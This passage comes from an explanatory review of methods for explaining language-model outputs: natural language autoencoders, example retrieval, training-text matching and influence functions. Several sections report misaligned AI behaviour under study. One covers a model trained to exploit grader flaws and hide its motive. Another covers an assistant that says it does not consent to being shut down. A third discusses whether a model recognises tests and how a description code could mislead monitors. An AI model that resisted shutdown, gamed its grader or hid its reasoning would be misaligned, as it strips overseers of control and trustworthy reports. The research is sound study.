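Suppose a description reads, "The customer mentions a colleague's promise, which is why the refund follows." The words about the promise may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. The rest of the sentence is a causal claim, which the reconstruction score doesn't test. Šekrst and Geld conclude that NLAs identify internal states without necessarily explaining what those states do.

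Their criticism also applies to Anthropic's use of NLAs to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test. In a test of destructive coding, the descriptions showed signs of this in 16 percent of cases, compared with under 1 percent of ordinary Claude conversations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern, even if the model had no belief that it was being tested.

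Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general limitation. Imagine that the verbalizer always writes "fault" when it means "promise" and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps them back. If σ is the swap, then

R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

so the reconstruction score is unchanged, while every human reader is misled. No score of this kind can guarantee that readers will understand a description correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that paraphrasing the Claude descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which is evidence against an extensive private code in those models.

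Denamganaï also tested descriptions of 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. A language model acting as judge had to pick a true account of each conversation from a set that also contained eight slightly altered versions. A score of 0 meant the evidence was no more useful than evidence from another conversation, and 100 percent meant perfect choices. The judge scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma with the NLA descriptions, compared with 92 to 100 percent with the transcript. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from than for determining its details.

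The results for causes are equally discouraging. In their study of unexpected replies to real prompts, Karvonen and colleagues also gave their predictors access to activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into labelled features. None of the three improved predictions of whether editing the prompt would change the reply. The NLA descriptions explicitly stated the relevant cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed behaviour.

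NLAs did better when the cause was missing from the transcript. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded it, and to hide this motive. Automated investigators that couldn't see the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and under 3 percent with other tools. In the refund case, the fault and the promise are already in the transcript, so a description that only mentions them adds little.

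### The November 2026 evaluation

Bazzani and Mossing built tests around questions that someone investigating a model might ask, using Qwen3-8B as the target. One set covered facts that the model represents but can't easily report, such as a blogger's age, the period of a piece of prose or an essay writer's native language. Qwen usually identified these better from NLA descriptions than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so part of the benefit came from Qwen's limited ability to infer such facts from text.

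Another test resembles the refund case more closely. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice examples in which a black square marked the right option, then answered questions in which the square marked a wrong one. In half of the 876 cases, Qwen answered correctly once the mark was removed, and in the other half it made the same mistake with or without it. A judge then used the NLA descriptions to try to tell the two groups apart.

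Bazzani and Mossing also tried four changes to the method:

| Change | How it works | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one | As good as or better than the original on nearly all tests, especially for information in early layers |
| Earlier positions | A further input summarises all preceding activations | Better at dating prose, about the same elsewhere |
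| Rewards for true claims | Opus 4.8 rewards true claims and penalises false ones for 50 extra rounds after the usual 500 | Much more accurate claims, but less sensitivity to concepts that the researchers inserted |
| Averaged activations | A quarter of the training examples use averages over 4 to 256 positions | Better results when one description covers a long stretch of text |

An NLA that combined the first three changes beat the original on most tests. Rewarding true claims worked only as a short final stage of training. When the researchers used these rewards throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

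Every score improved sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words but got worse at dating prose and at naming the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the explanations may lose details useful to an investigator as they gain details more useful for reconstruction.

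Neither the changes nor longer training helped with the misleading marks. This may be because activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, but Denamganaï's results suggest otherwise, at least for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. In a similar test, a simple classifier could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. A shop that already suspects the promise could therefore train such a classifier on conversations labelled using paired runs. A verbalizer is more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

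## Retrieving similar examples and matching text

Instead of describing the reasons for the refund in words, the shop can put other cases beside it. Three different things go by the name of examples:

- Nearest neighbours are the stored cases most like the current one. They answer the question "Which earlier conversations resemble this one?"
- Prototypes are a few cases that stand for a whole group. They answer "What do the assistant's refunds usually look like?"
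- Matching text consists of training documents that contain the same words as the reply. It answers "Where has this wording appeared before?"

It is easy to read any of them as an answer to "Why did the assistant grant this refund?", which is a different question.

### Finding the nearest conversations

To find neighbours, software turns each conversation into a list of numbers and ranks the stored lists by their similarity to the current one. The usual score is cosine similarity:

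cos(a, b) = Σ_i a_i b_i / (√Σ_i a_i² · √Σ_i b_i²)

It is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The numbers can come from word counts, from a separate embedding model or from the assistant's own activations, and this choice largely determines which neighbours appear. Take an invented representation with one number each for kettle, toaster, fault and promise, set to 0 if the feature is absent. In one version the product counts for 3 and the other features for 1. In another, the promise counts for 3 and the rest for 1. The refund case, a broken kettle with a promise, then has these similarities to four past conversations:

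| Past conversation | Decision | Similarity, product weighted | Similarity, promise weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken kettle, no promise | Refused | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Working kettle, no promise | Refused | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Broken toaster, promise | Refunded | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Working toaster, promise | Refunded | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The two versions rank the conversations in opposite orders. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers, so the shop can't read off what the embedding weights most heavily.

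Of the three sources, the assistant's own activations are the best for explaining the assistant, because two conversations have similar activations when the network represents them similarly. But activations also contain information that the network never uses, so this similarity doesn't show that the assistant decided both cases for the same reason.

The number of neighbours, k, also matters. A single neighbour may be an oddity, but a long list will include many cases that have little to do with the reply. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) varied k when searching for the sources of code fragments in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. The true source was among the 25 nearest candidates for 74.8 percent of queries and among the 200 nearest for 81.6 percent. After a stricter comparison reordered the candidates, going beyond 50 made almost no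 difference. Software can reorder 50 candidates in a fraction of a millisecond, but a supervisor has to read every conversation. Three to five neighbours is more sensible for people, with a minimum similarity below which the shop shows nothing.

### Prototypes and criticisms

A manager who wants to know what the assistant's refunds are like in general needs a few cases that cover the whole collection. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo proposed a way to choose them in a 2016 paper, *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* Their method looks for the m prototypes z whose distribution is closest to that of all n cases x. The measure of closeness is the maximum mean discrepancy, where smaller is better:

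MMD² = (1/n²) Σ_i,j s(x_i, x_j) − (2/nm) Σ_i,j s(x_i, z_j) + (1/m²) Σ_i,j s(z_i, z_j)

Here s is a similarity score. The first term does not depend on which prototypes the method picks. The second favours prototypes that resemble many cases, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble one another.

Suppose that of 100 past refunds, 48 were for broken kettles, 42 for broken toasters and 10 for working goods that a colleague had promised to take back. Let s be 1 for two cases of the same kind and 0 otherwise. If the manager asks for two prototypes, a broken kettle and a broken toaster give a discrepancy of 0.017, while a broken kettle and a promised refund give 0.34. So the method picks the two broken appliances, and the manager concludes that the assistant refunds faulty goods.

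Criticisms correct this impression. They are cases that the prototypes represent badly, and the method finds them with a function that compares how common a kind of case is in the collection and among the prototypes:

w(x) = (1/n) Σ_i s(x, x_i) − (1/m) Σ_j s(x, z_j)

Its value is −0.02 for the kettles, −0.08 for the toasters and 0.10 for the promised refunds. The promised refunds are furthest from zero, so one of them becomes the first criticism. (The name is a little misleading, since a criticism finds fault with the choice of prototypes and not with the assistant.)

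Prototypes and criticisms would be the same for every refund in the collection, so they can't explain a particular reply. But a manager who learns that the assistant sometimes refunds working goods has a good reason to test the effect of promises.

### Opposing and varied examples

Retrieved cases that all ended like the current one don't show what would have led to a different decision, and they are often near-copies of each other. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, tackled both problems for classifiers with two possible labels. Their method starts from influence scores, which estimate how much each training example helped or hurt the prediction. It then sorts the influential examples into four groups:

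| Effect on the prediction | Same label as the current case | Opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | Support | Support by contrast |
| Hurt | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

From each group, AIDE picks a small set E of examples z that maximises

Σ_z∈E (α|I(z)| + βP(z)) + γD(E)

where I is the influence score and P is the cosine similarity to the current case. D is the diversity of the set, defined as 1 minus the average similarity between its members. Three kettle conversations with similarities of 0.95 to each other would have a diversity of only 0.05. The experiments used weights of 0.2 for influence, 0.8 for similarity and 0.5 for diversity.

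The groups AIDE shows depend on what the user wants to know. It shows the two groups that helped when a prediction looks correct, Support and Oppose when it is ambiguous, and all four groups when it is wrong. In one case, a classifier labelled a photograph of a fish as a dog. The supporting and opposing examples all had people in them, whereas the supporting examples with the opposite label did not, which suggested that the classifier had learned to associate people with dogs. Other fish photographs with people in them were also misclassified.

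Nematov and colleagues also planted rules in a set of text messages, for example by adding 110 French messages and labelling 88 of them as spam. When AIDE explained the classification of a French message, 99 percent of the supporting examples followed the rule and 90 percent of the opposing ones broke it. Ordinary influence functions did about as well on this rule, but on a rule about short messages with question marks, only 52 percent of their supporting examples followed the rule, compared with 88 percent of AIDE's. This is good evidence that AIDE's selection of examples can find a pattern in the labels, at least when the pattern is simple and the classifier has learned it.

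The user study is much weaker evidence. Thirty-three volunteers, from master's students to professors, rated AIDE's explanations. According to the detailed counts, 31 agreed that the explanation helped them understand a correct prediction, 26 said so for a wrong prediction and 24 for an ambiguous one. Thirty-two agreed that the contrast between groups had helped and one was neutral, although the paper's summary gives 100 percent. Nematov and colleagues left out a comparison with other methods because they feared that participants would guess which one the researchers preferred, so the study can't show that AIDE's examples are better than simpler ones. Participants also didn't have to predict what the classifier would do next, so the ratings measure plausibility at most.

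None of this work involved conversation. The shop's past conversations also may not have been in the training data, and if they weren't, they have no influence to estimate. The shop can still adopt the idea of showing opposing and varied cases, using similarity alone to choose them.

### Three kettles and a promise

Suppose the shop retrieves the three past conversations closest to the refund case. The first concerns a kettle that leaks, the second a kettle that trips the fuse and the third a kettle with a broken switch. All three customers wrote after the 30-day limit and mentioned a colleague's promise in half a sentence near the end, and the assistant gave all of them a refund. A supervisor would probably overlook the promise and conclude that the assistant makes exceptions for faulty kettles. Like the refund case, all three conversations involve a kettle, a fault, a late request and a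 promise, so they can't show which of these led to the refund.

It is better to search for the closest conversation that ended in a refusal. Suppose this search finds a customer whose kettle stopped heating after 41 days and who mentioned no promise. This case and the refund case have the same product, the same fault and nearly the same delay, but opposite decisions. The promise is the obvious remaining difference. An embedding that gives most weight to the product was a handicap in the first search, but it is useful here because it holds the product constant.

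A single pair can mislead, especially if someone searched for it. At the 90 percent refund rate used earlier, a friendly greeting that makes no difference will still appear to have caused the refund in 9 percent of pairs. Someone who searches 20 such pairs has an 85 percent chance of finding at least one in which the greeting appears to have caused the refund.

The shop should therefore collect as many pairs as it can and count how many show a refund only for the customer with the promise and how many show the reverse. If the refund rate is 90 percent with the promise and 35 percent without it, about 12 of 20 pairs would fall in the first group and about one in the second. For the greeting, about two would fall in each group.

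Even a lopsided count is not conclusive, because real conversations differ in ways that nobody has recorded. For example, customers who mention a promise may also write more insistently, and the assistant could be responding to that. Comparing the pairs is an easy way to discover that the promise might matter, but to confirm it, the shop still has to delete the promise from the same conversation and run the assistant again.

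### How OLMoTrace matches a reply to training text

Text matching starts from the words of the reply. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The system takes a finished reply and goes through five steps:

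1. Find the longest spans of the reply that occur word for word in the training data. A span may not run past the end of a sentence or line, begin or end in the middle of a word, or lie inside a longer matching span.
2. Keep the spans that are least likely to match by accident. The system multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens and keeps the spans with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain rare words. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the reply, or 23 for a reply of 450 tokens.
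3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine score based on shared words, using the user's prompt and the reply together as the query.

The software uses a suffix array for the first step, because reading through the training data for every reply would take far too long. A suffix array lists every position in the training text in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Suppose the reply contains "faulty goods are exempt". In the list, this phrase would fall between "faulty goods are covered" and "faulty goods may be returned". One of these two neighbours must share the longest opening with the phrase, so the software compares the phrase only with them and finds the match "faulty goods are". Finding the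 phrase's place in the list takes about 40 steps, because each step halves the part left to search. The software runs this search from every position in the reply in parallel.

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations from the developers' own use of the models. The replies averaged 458 tokens, and the steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per reply, fast enough to show the results while the user is still reading.

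The matching is dependable. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt the procedure as a tool called SimpleTrace and tested it on 360 passages from known training documents. It found the exact text every time and the original document for 357 passages; the other three occurred in more than ten documents. SimpleTrace also fixes a small problem with the fourth step. Two overlapping spans can each occur in the training data even if their combination does not, so SimpleTrace merges them only when the combined text occurs too.

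### What the matches are good for

Liu and colleagues give three examples of how people might use the system. In the first, a model writes that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the user opens a matching web page to check whether the source is trustworthy. In the second, a Tolkien-style story contains the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", which also appears in a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. In the third, a model solves a competition mathematics problem, and one line of its calculation, which ends in 210, also appears in the data from the last stage of training.

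The first use is the most convincing because the user needs only the document, not a theory of where the model got the sentence. The mathematics example is harder to interpret because the model may have memorised that line, or may have learned to do such calculations from thousands of others and arrived at the same result.

The documents are also less relevant than the highlighting might suggest. GPT-4o rated how well each document's topic fit the prompt and reply on a scale from 0 to 3. The top documents averaged 1.82, and 63 percent of them scored 2 or 3. The other 37 percent were too general or about something else.

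Short or common phrases are easy to match in training data. When Barmina and colleagues prompted three models with ordinary sentences, most of the outputs that occurred in full in the training data were short, such as "Thank you!" The longest matching span in an output averaged 13 to 18 tokens, and at most 0.03 percent of outputs were full matches of 50 tokens or more. These models were continuing text, not conversing, but a polite customer-service reply would presumably produce many equally uninformative matches.

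### Renamed words and missing promises

Exact matching fails when the model changes a few words. Gurioli and colleagues took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some recurring names with random strings, and used OLMoTrace to find the source. For fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace had a mean reciprocal rank of 44.3 percent. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the position of the true source in the results, so it is 100 percent if the source always comes first. Each replaced name breaks a long match into shorter ones that many documents share.

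Their own system first retrieves the 100 nearest pieces of code by cosine similarity, then compares many short character sequences, most of which stay the same when a name changes. It scored 89.6 percent, but the comparison is not quite fair, because only half of its queries had gone through the renaming. That probably explains little of the gap, since raising the chance of replacing each eligible name from 10 to 60 percent lowered their system's score by only 4 points on average.

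In the refund case, the assistant could have learned its rule about faulty goods from a staff manual that says "defective items may be returned at any time", even if the manual and the reply share no useful phrases. An embedding search might find the manual, and so might a newer tool such as SoftMatcha 2, which tolerates changed words.

However, searches of this kind would not find the reason for the refund, because they match the text of the reply and so miss anything it leaves out. The assistant's reply cites the fault but never mentions the promise, so the matching spans will come from documents about faulty goods. The customer's message does mention the promise, but OLMoTrace uses that message only to rank documents it has already found.

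Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked at where in a response the matches occur. They had OLMo-2-32B reason about moral dilemmas, explain itself and give a decision, then traced 26,382 English responses with OLMoTrace's method. About 3.1 percent of the tokens overlapped with the retrieved training text. Of the matching tokens, 86 percent were in the reasoning, 12 percent in the explanation and about 1 percent in the decision. Correct and incorrect responses overlapped with the training data equally often. They conclude that the model abstracts from varied training material and does not reproduce memorised judgments.

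These figures only weakly support that claim, though it may still be true. The decision is a very short part of the response, so it could contain few of the matching tokens. The procedure also discards short and common spans, such as a bare verdict. It limits how many spans it keeps, so the total overlap may be higher than 3.1 percent. The finding does mean that someone who reads the matched documents mostly learns about how the reasoning is phrased. Some of the matches were just wording from the prompt or the standard labels of the output format.

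### When the retrieved case is the cause

A retrieval chatbot returns a stored answer, so the exchange it matched is a faithful explanation of its reply. Deleting that exchange would make the chatbot return the answer attached to the next-closest message. Similarly, when a classifier takes a vote among the k nearest cases, those cases are a faithful explanation of its output.

A language-model assistant that looks up documents before it replies is an intermediate case. The returns policy was in the assistant's context, so it could have affected the refund, but the assistant may have ignored it. Deleting the policy and sampling new replies would show whether it had an effect.

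OLMoTrace searches the training data only after the reply is complete, so the search can't have affected the reply. The matching documents may still have shaped the model's weights, and Liu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that training examples with the same wording as the reply are likely to be influential. This is reasonable for a long, unusual sentence, but much less so for a phrase that occurs in thousands of documents, because the model could have learned it without any one of them. In their list of limitations, Liu and colleagues are more cautious and tell readers not to interpret the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the output.

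Steerling-8B, a 2026 language model from Guide Labs, shows that the distinction matters even in a model designed to be interpretable. Part of each prediction passes through named concepts, and because the last step is a simple sum, the developers can calculate exactly how much each concept added to a token's score. The model also offers to trace its output to training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how this works:

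1. Divide the output into chunks and average the model's internal representation over each one.
2. Use a small trained network to convert this average into the format of a different model's embeddings.
3. Search about 11 billion chunks of training text, which that other model has embedded, for those with the highest cosine similarity.

Madsen and colleagues search for text that resembles the output because calculating influence exactly would be intractable at this scale. They say this does not estimate the effect of removing a training example, and call it "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They still expect the results to be useful because text that shares concepts with the output should lie close to it.

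When 1,000 chunks from the compressed search index were used as queries, 96.8 percent appeared among their own ten nearest results. This shows that the compression loses little, but the test didn't check whether the retrieved chunks had anything to do with the output.

If the shop's assistant offered the same feature, it would probably retrieve training text about broken appliances and late returns to explain the refund. A manual telling staff to honour a colleague's promise might rank far below these, even if the assistant would have refused the refund had it not been trained on that manual. Finding such a document requires estimating how each training example changed the weights.

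## Estimating which training examples shaped the reply

Training data attribution scores each training example by estimating how the probability of a reply would change if the developer removed that example or gave it slightly more weight in training. Suppose the assistant's training data includes the manual that tells staff to honour a colleague's promise. If the manual shaped the reply about the refund, then training the assistant without it, or with slightly more weight on it, would have changed the probability of that reply.

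The wording of the question matters because removing a document, reweighting it and replacing a whole mixture of data are different counterfactuals, and an estimate for one does not carry over to another, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. Retraining without the manual would directly answer the question about removal, but a developer can't repeat that for every document. Influence functions instead estimate the answer from the trained model.

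### From a small reweighting to a formula

Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions from statistics into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on training example z for a model with weights θ. The loss is lower when the model predicts z better. Training adjusts the weights to minimise J(θ), the average loss over n examples, and θ̂ denotes the weights that minimise it.

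The derivation uses the gradient ∇L and the Hessian H. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian describes how the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights move, and therefore how strongly the training data as a whole constrains the weights.

1. Give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ).
2. At the new minimum the total slope is zero: ∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.
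3. Write the new weights as θ̂ + Δ. The slope of J was zero at θ̂, so after a small move it is about HΔ. The slope of L(z, θ) changes a little too, but ε multiplies that change, so the derivation ignores it. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.
4. Solve for the change in the weights:

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Now let f(θ) be the log-probability of the assistant's reply in its context. Multiplying the change in the weights by the slope of f gives the change in f:

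change in f ≈ −ε ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n.

With this f, a document can score highly because it made the reply's wording more likely, rather than its decision. Fixed-reply targets had the same problem with deletions from the context, and a contrast also helps here. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) ranks training examples by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. The shop could do the same with a reply that grants the refund and one that refuses it.

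Influence also differs from similarity. When Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made it less confident that a test image was a 7. Those images would have counted as support in a nearest-neighbour search.

### Four past conversations

For example, a model might have a single weight, θ, which it predicts for every customer. Its training data consists of four past conversations with outcomes 0, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means a refund. The loss is half the squared error, ½(y − θ)², so the best θ is the average outcome, 0.25.

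For the conversation that ended in a refund, the gradient is θ − y = 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The Hessian is 1. Removing the conversation means ε = −1/4, so the estimated change is

Δ ≈ −(−1/4) × (1/1) × (−0.75) = −0.1875

Without that conversation the outcomes are 0, 0 and 0, so the fitted value really falls to 0, a change of −0.25.

The gap comes entirely from the term that step 3 ignored. Removing the conversation removes its quarter of the curvature as well as its pull towards 1. The Hessian therefore falls from 1 to 0.75, and the true change in θ is −0.1875 / 0.75 = −0.25. In this model the estimate is always (1 − 1/n) times the true change, so with 1,000 conversations it would be 99.9 percent of it. Estimates for a neural network have further errors that more data doesn't remove, because the curvature also changes as the weights move.

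Adding up the scores of several examples can also misstate the effect of removing them together. If the outcomes were 0, 0, 1 and 1, the fitted value would be 0.5. Removing either refund alone would lower it by 0.167, but removing both would lower it by 0.5, more than the two separate effects combined. The influence estimates, 0.125 each, add up to 0.25, half the true fall.

Influence functions work best when a few examples determine the outcome. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, and deliberately left only four children in the data, three of whom had returned. For a child the model misclassified, those four had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The model's weights were much less informative, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

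### Following the training run

An influence function uses only the finished model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which follows the training run instead. Each training step on example z changes the weights, and so changes the loss on the reply z′. The ideal score for z is the total decrease in that loss over all the steps that used z. For one small step of size η, the decrease is about η times the dot product of the loss gradients for z and z′, which is positive when learning z also makes the reply more likely.

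Developers don't save the weights after every step, but they do save occasional copies, called checkpoints. The practical version adds up the products at k of them:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ_i η_i ∇L(z, θ_i) · ∇L(z′, θ_i)

The four conversations illustrate the step-by-step sum. θ starts at 0 and moves twice, each time by 0.1 times the sum of the four errors, first to 0.1 and then to 0.16. For a new refund z′, the past refund scores 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.181, and each of the three refusals scores 0.1 × (0 × −1 + 0.1 × −0.9) = −0.009. The four scores add up to 0.154, close to the actual fall of 0.147 in the loss on a refund.

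The checkpoint version leaves out everything that happened between checkpoints. It assumes that training used each example once in each interval, with a constant step size, and it ignores the order of the examples. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes ignoring the order as a benefit, because the result is closer to the average over possible training runs.

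Many users go further and keep only the final checkpoint. This saves computation but risks a less accurate estimate, because gradients shrink once the loss has flattened out. In a test on handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training approximated the full calculation better than the last one. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) adds that gradient products overestimate the influence of outliers with very large gradients. Many later methods therefore scale every gradient to the same length.

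TracIn and influence functions differ most in how they score duplicates. If the training data contained 200 copies of the staff manual, removing one would change almost nothing, so an influence function should give each copy a score near zero. TracIn divides up the whole fall in loss, so the scores of the 200 copies add up to roughly what they contributed together. Pruthi and colleagues consider measuring the effect of removal inferior for this reason. Their view is reasonable for someone who wants to know where a model's behavior came from, but a developer who is about to delete one document needs to know what removing it would change.

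### Making the Hessian small enough

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. The formula also assumes that training reached a unique minimum, but developers stop training before that point, and many sets of weights may fit the data equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, address both problems by approximation. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights, and add a small constant (damping) so that the matrix can be inverted. With these changes, the score describes a model that fits z slightly better while keeping its weights and outputs close to the current ones, rather than a model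 retrained from scratch. It can therefore miss abilities that form through large, coordinated changes in the weights.

The matrix is still far too big, so K-FAC splits it by layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block of the matrix has 10¹² entries. K-FAC builds that block from two matrices with a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then remeasures the curvature along each direction that K-FAC found.

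| Approximation | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton with damping | How the loss curves as the outputs change | How the outputs curve as the weights change |
| K-FAC | Curvature within each layer | Interactions between layers, and any dependence between a layer's inputs and its output gradients |
| EK-FAC | The same, with corrected strengths | Interactions between layers, and correlations between K-FAC's directions |
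| TrackStar | Curvature among randomly compressed gradients, in separate blocks | Interactions between blocks, and whatever the compression loses |
| Gradient similarity | The match between two gradients | All curvature |

More complex methods aren't always more accurate. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC came much closer to the nearby-model target than plain gradient products did, and about as close as an older, far slower iterative solver. But Sindlinger and colleagues, working with small GPT-2-type models, saw no clear improvement from EK-FAC's extra correction and used K-FAC.

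Even when the Hessian takes little compute to approximate, estimating influence requires a gradient for every candidate document. Computing these for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried keeping only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses influence that doesn't depend on shared words. As an alternative, they compressed the gradients of many queries and compared each training passage with all of them in one scan. They also calculated influence only through the feedforward layers, which hold most of the weights, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

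### The assistant that objected to being shut down

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, and were the first to do so with models of this size. Their best-known query came from a conversation in which a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant replies, "I do not consent to being shut down", and says that it enjoys living and learning.

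For the smallest model, the highest-ranked passages were about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and a struggling Israeli coalition government. They had little in common with the reply beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks a departing crew why they can't stay. The next described a man dying of thirst in a desert, facing a snake. Among passages chosen for their shared words, the top one was a monologue by the quarrelling body parts of someone with chronic illnesses. These three passages share few words with the reply, but all concern carrying on when faced with an ending.

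Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions in its training data. They consider the results only weak evidence against the possibility that the model was planning for its own survival, because the influence of a general planning ability might be spread across so many passages that no single one would stand out.

A more basic limitation is that the influence scores came from the four models, which had only been pretrained, while the reply came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The scores therefore help explain how a model becomes able to produce such a reply, not why the assistant produced this one. The search also covered only part of the pretraining data, so it probably missed more influential passages.

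### From shared words to shared themes

Other queries showed the same change with model size. In one, the assistant rejects a deal between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules because it would encourage a race to the bottom. The smallest model's top passage used the phrase "race to the bottom" in a discussion of parody. The largest model's top passage was about designing goals for a robot so that it doesn't cause damage.

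A plausible reason is that two texts influence each other when they rely on the same weights. In a small model, the texts about Hal and the assistant may share little beyond the weights for particular words, whereas a larger model may have weights that respond to any character who faces an ending. Results by layer fit this account. For a sentence about measuring inflation, the passages identified as influential in the lower and upper layers of the 52-billion-parameter model contained the phrase "consumer price index", while the one identified in the middle layers was a general text on economic indicators.

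The pattern may look tidier than it is, because Grosse and colleagues usually left out passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens. Many of these passages seemed irrelevant, but it is unknown whether their estimated influence was real or an error.

Abstraction was also limited by word order. A training passage had much more influence when text resembling the prompt came before text resembling the reply. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, a passage with each English sentence before its translation scored 0.116. With the order reversed, it scored 0.030, only slightly more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone. By analogy, "if a colleague has promised a refund, pay it" might score much higher for the assistant's reply than "pay a refund if a colleague has promised it". These scores estimate the effects of small changes around the finished weights, so full training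 might still transfer knowledge between the two orders.

### Scoring data against a concept

Larger models haven't made the problem of shared words disappear. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that it comes partly from using one particular reply as the target, since any reply contains incidental words. They replace the reply's log-probability with the strength of an internal direction:

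f_v(x) = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the activation at a chosen layer for input x, and v is a direction in activation space that represents a concept such as sycophancy. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. A high score now means that training on the example would strengthen the concept.

In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Kowal and colleagues note that the top feature for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the one for ordinary influence, but that ratio means little because the two scores measure changes in different quantities.

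The stronger evidence comes from filtering the training data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless examples and half flawed ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the models and had another model rate the replies for evil or sycophancy. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions across the datasets.

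Two shortcuts avoid gradients. Projection Difference measures, along v, the difference between the activation for the training reply and the activation for the reply the model would have written anyway. Vector Filter measures only the training reply's activation along v. On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, Projection Difference 142 and Vector Filter 57. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the training data was very different from the behaviour it caused, as when mathematical mistakes made a model more "evil".

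Vector Filter did best in the test closest to dialogue. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of assistant conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English data raised the model's score on multi-turn conversations from 38 to 67, but it also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5 percent of the data that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same conversation score with an evil score of 0.8. This is useful for cleaning data, but all the evil scores are very low, and the test didn't involve tracing individual replies to training examples.

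In the refund case, an engineer would already have to suspect that promises matter, and would need a direction for something like "a colleague's promise binds the shop". Even a document with a high score might strengthen the model's representation of promises without making refunds more likely.

### Running the question backwards

DABGO, a method from Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, starts from the reply and looks at what happens to the training data:

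1. Copy the model and train the copy on the reply for ten steps of gradient descent, which makes the reply more likely.
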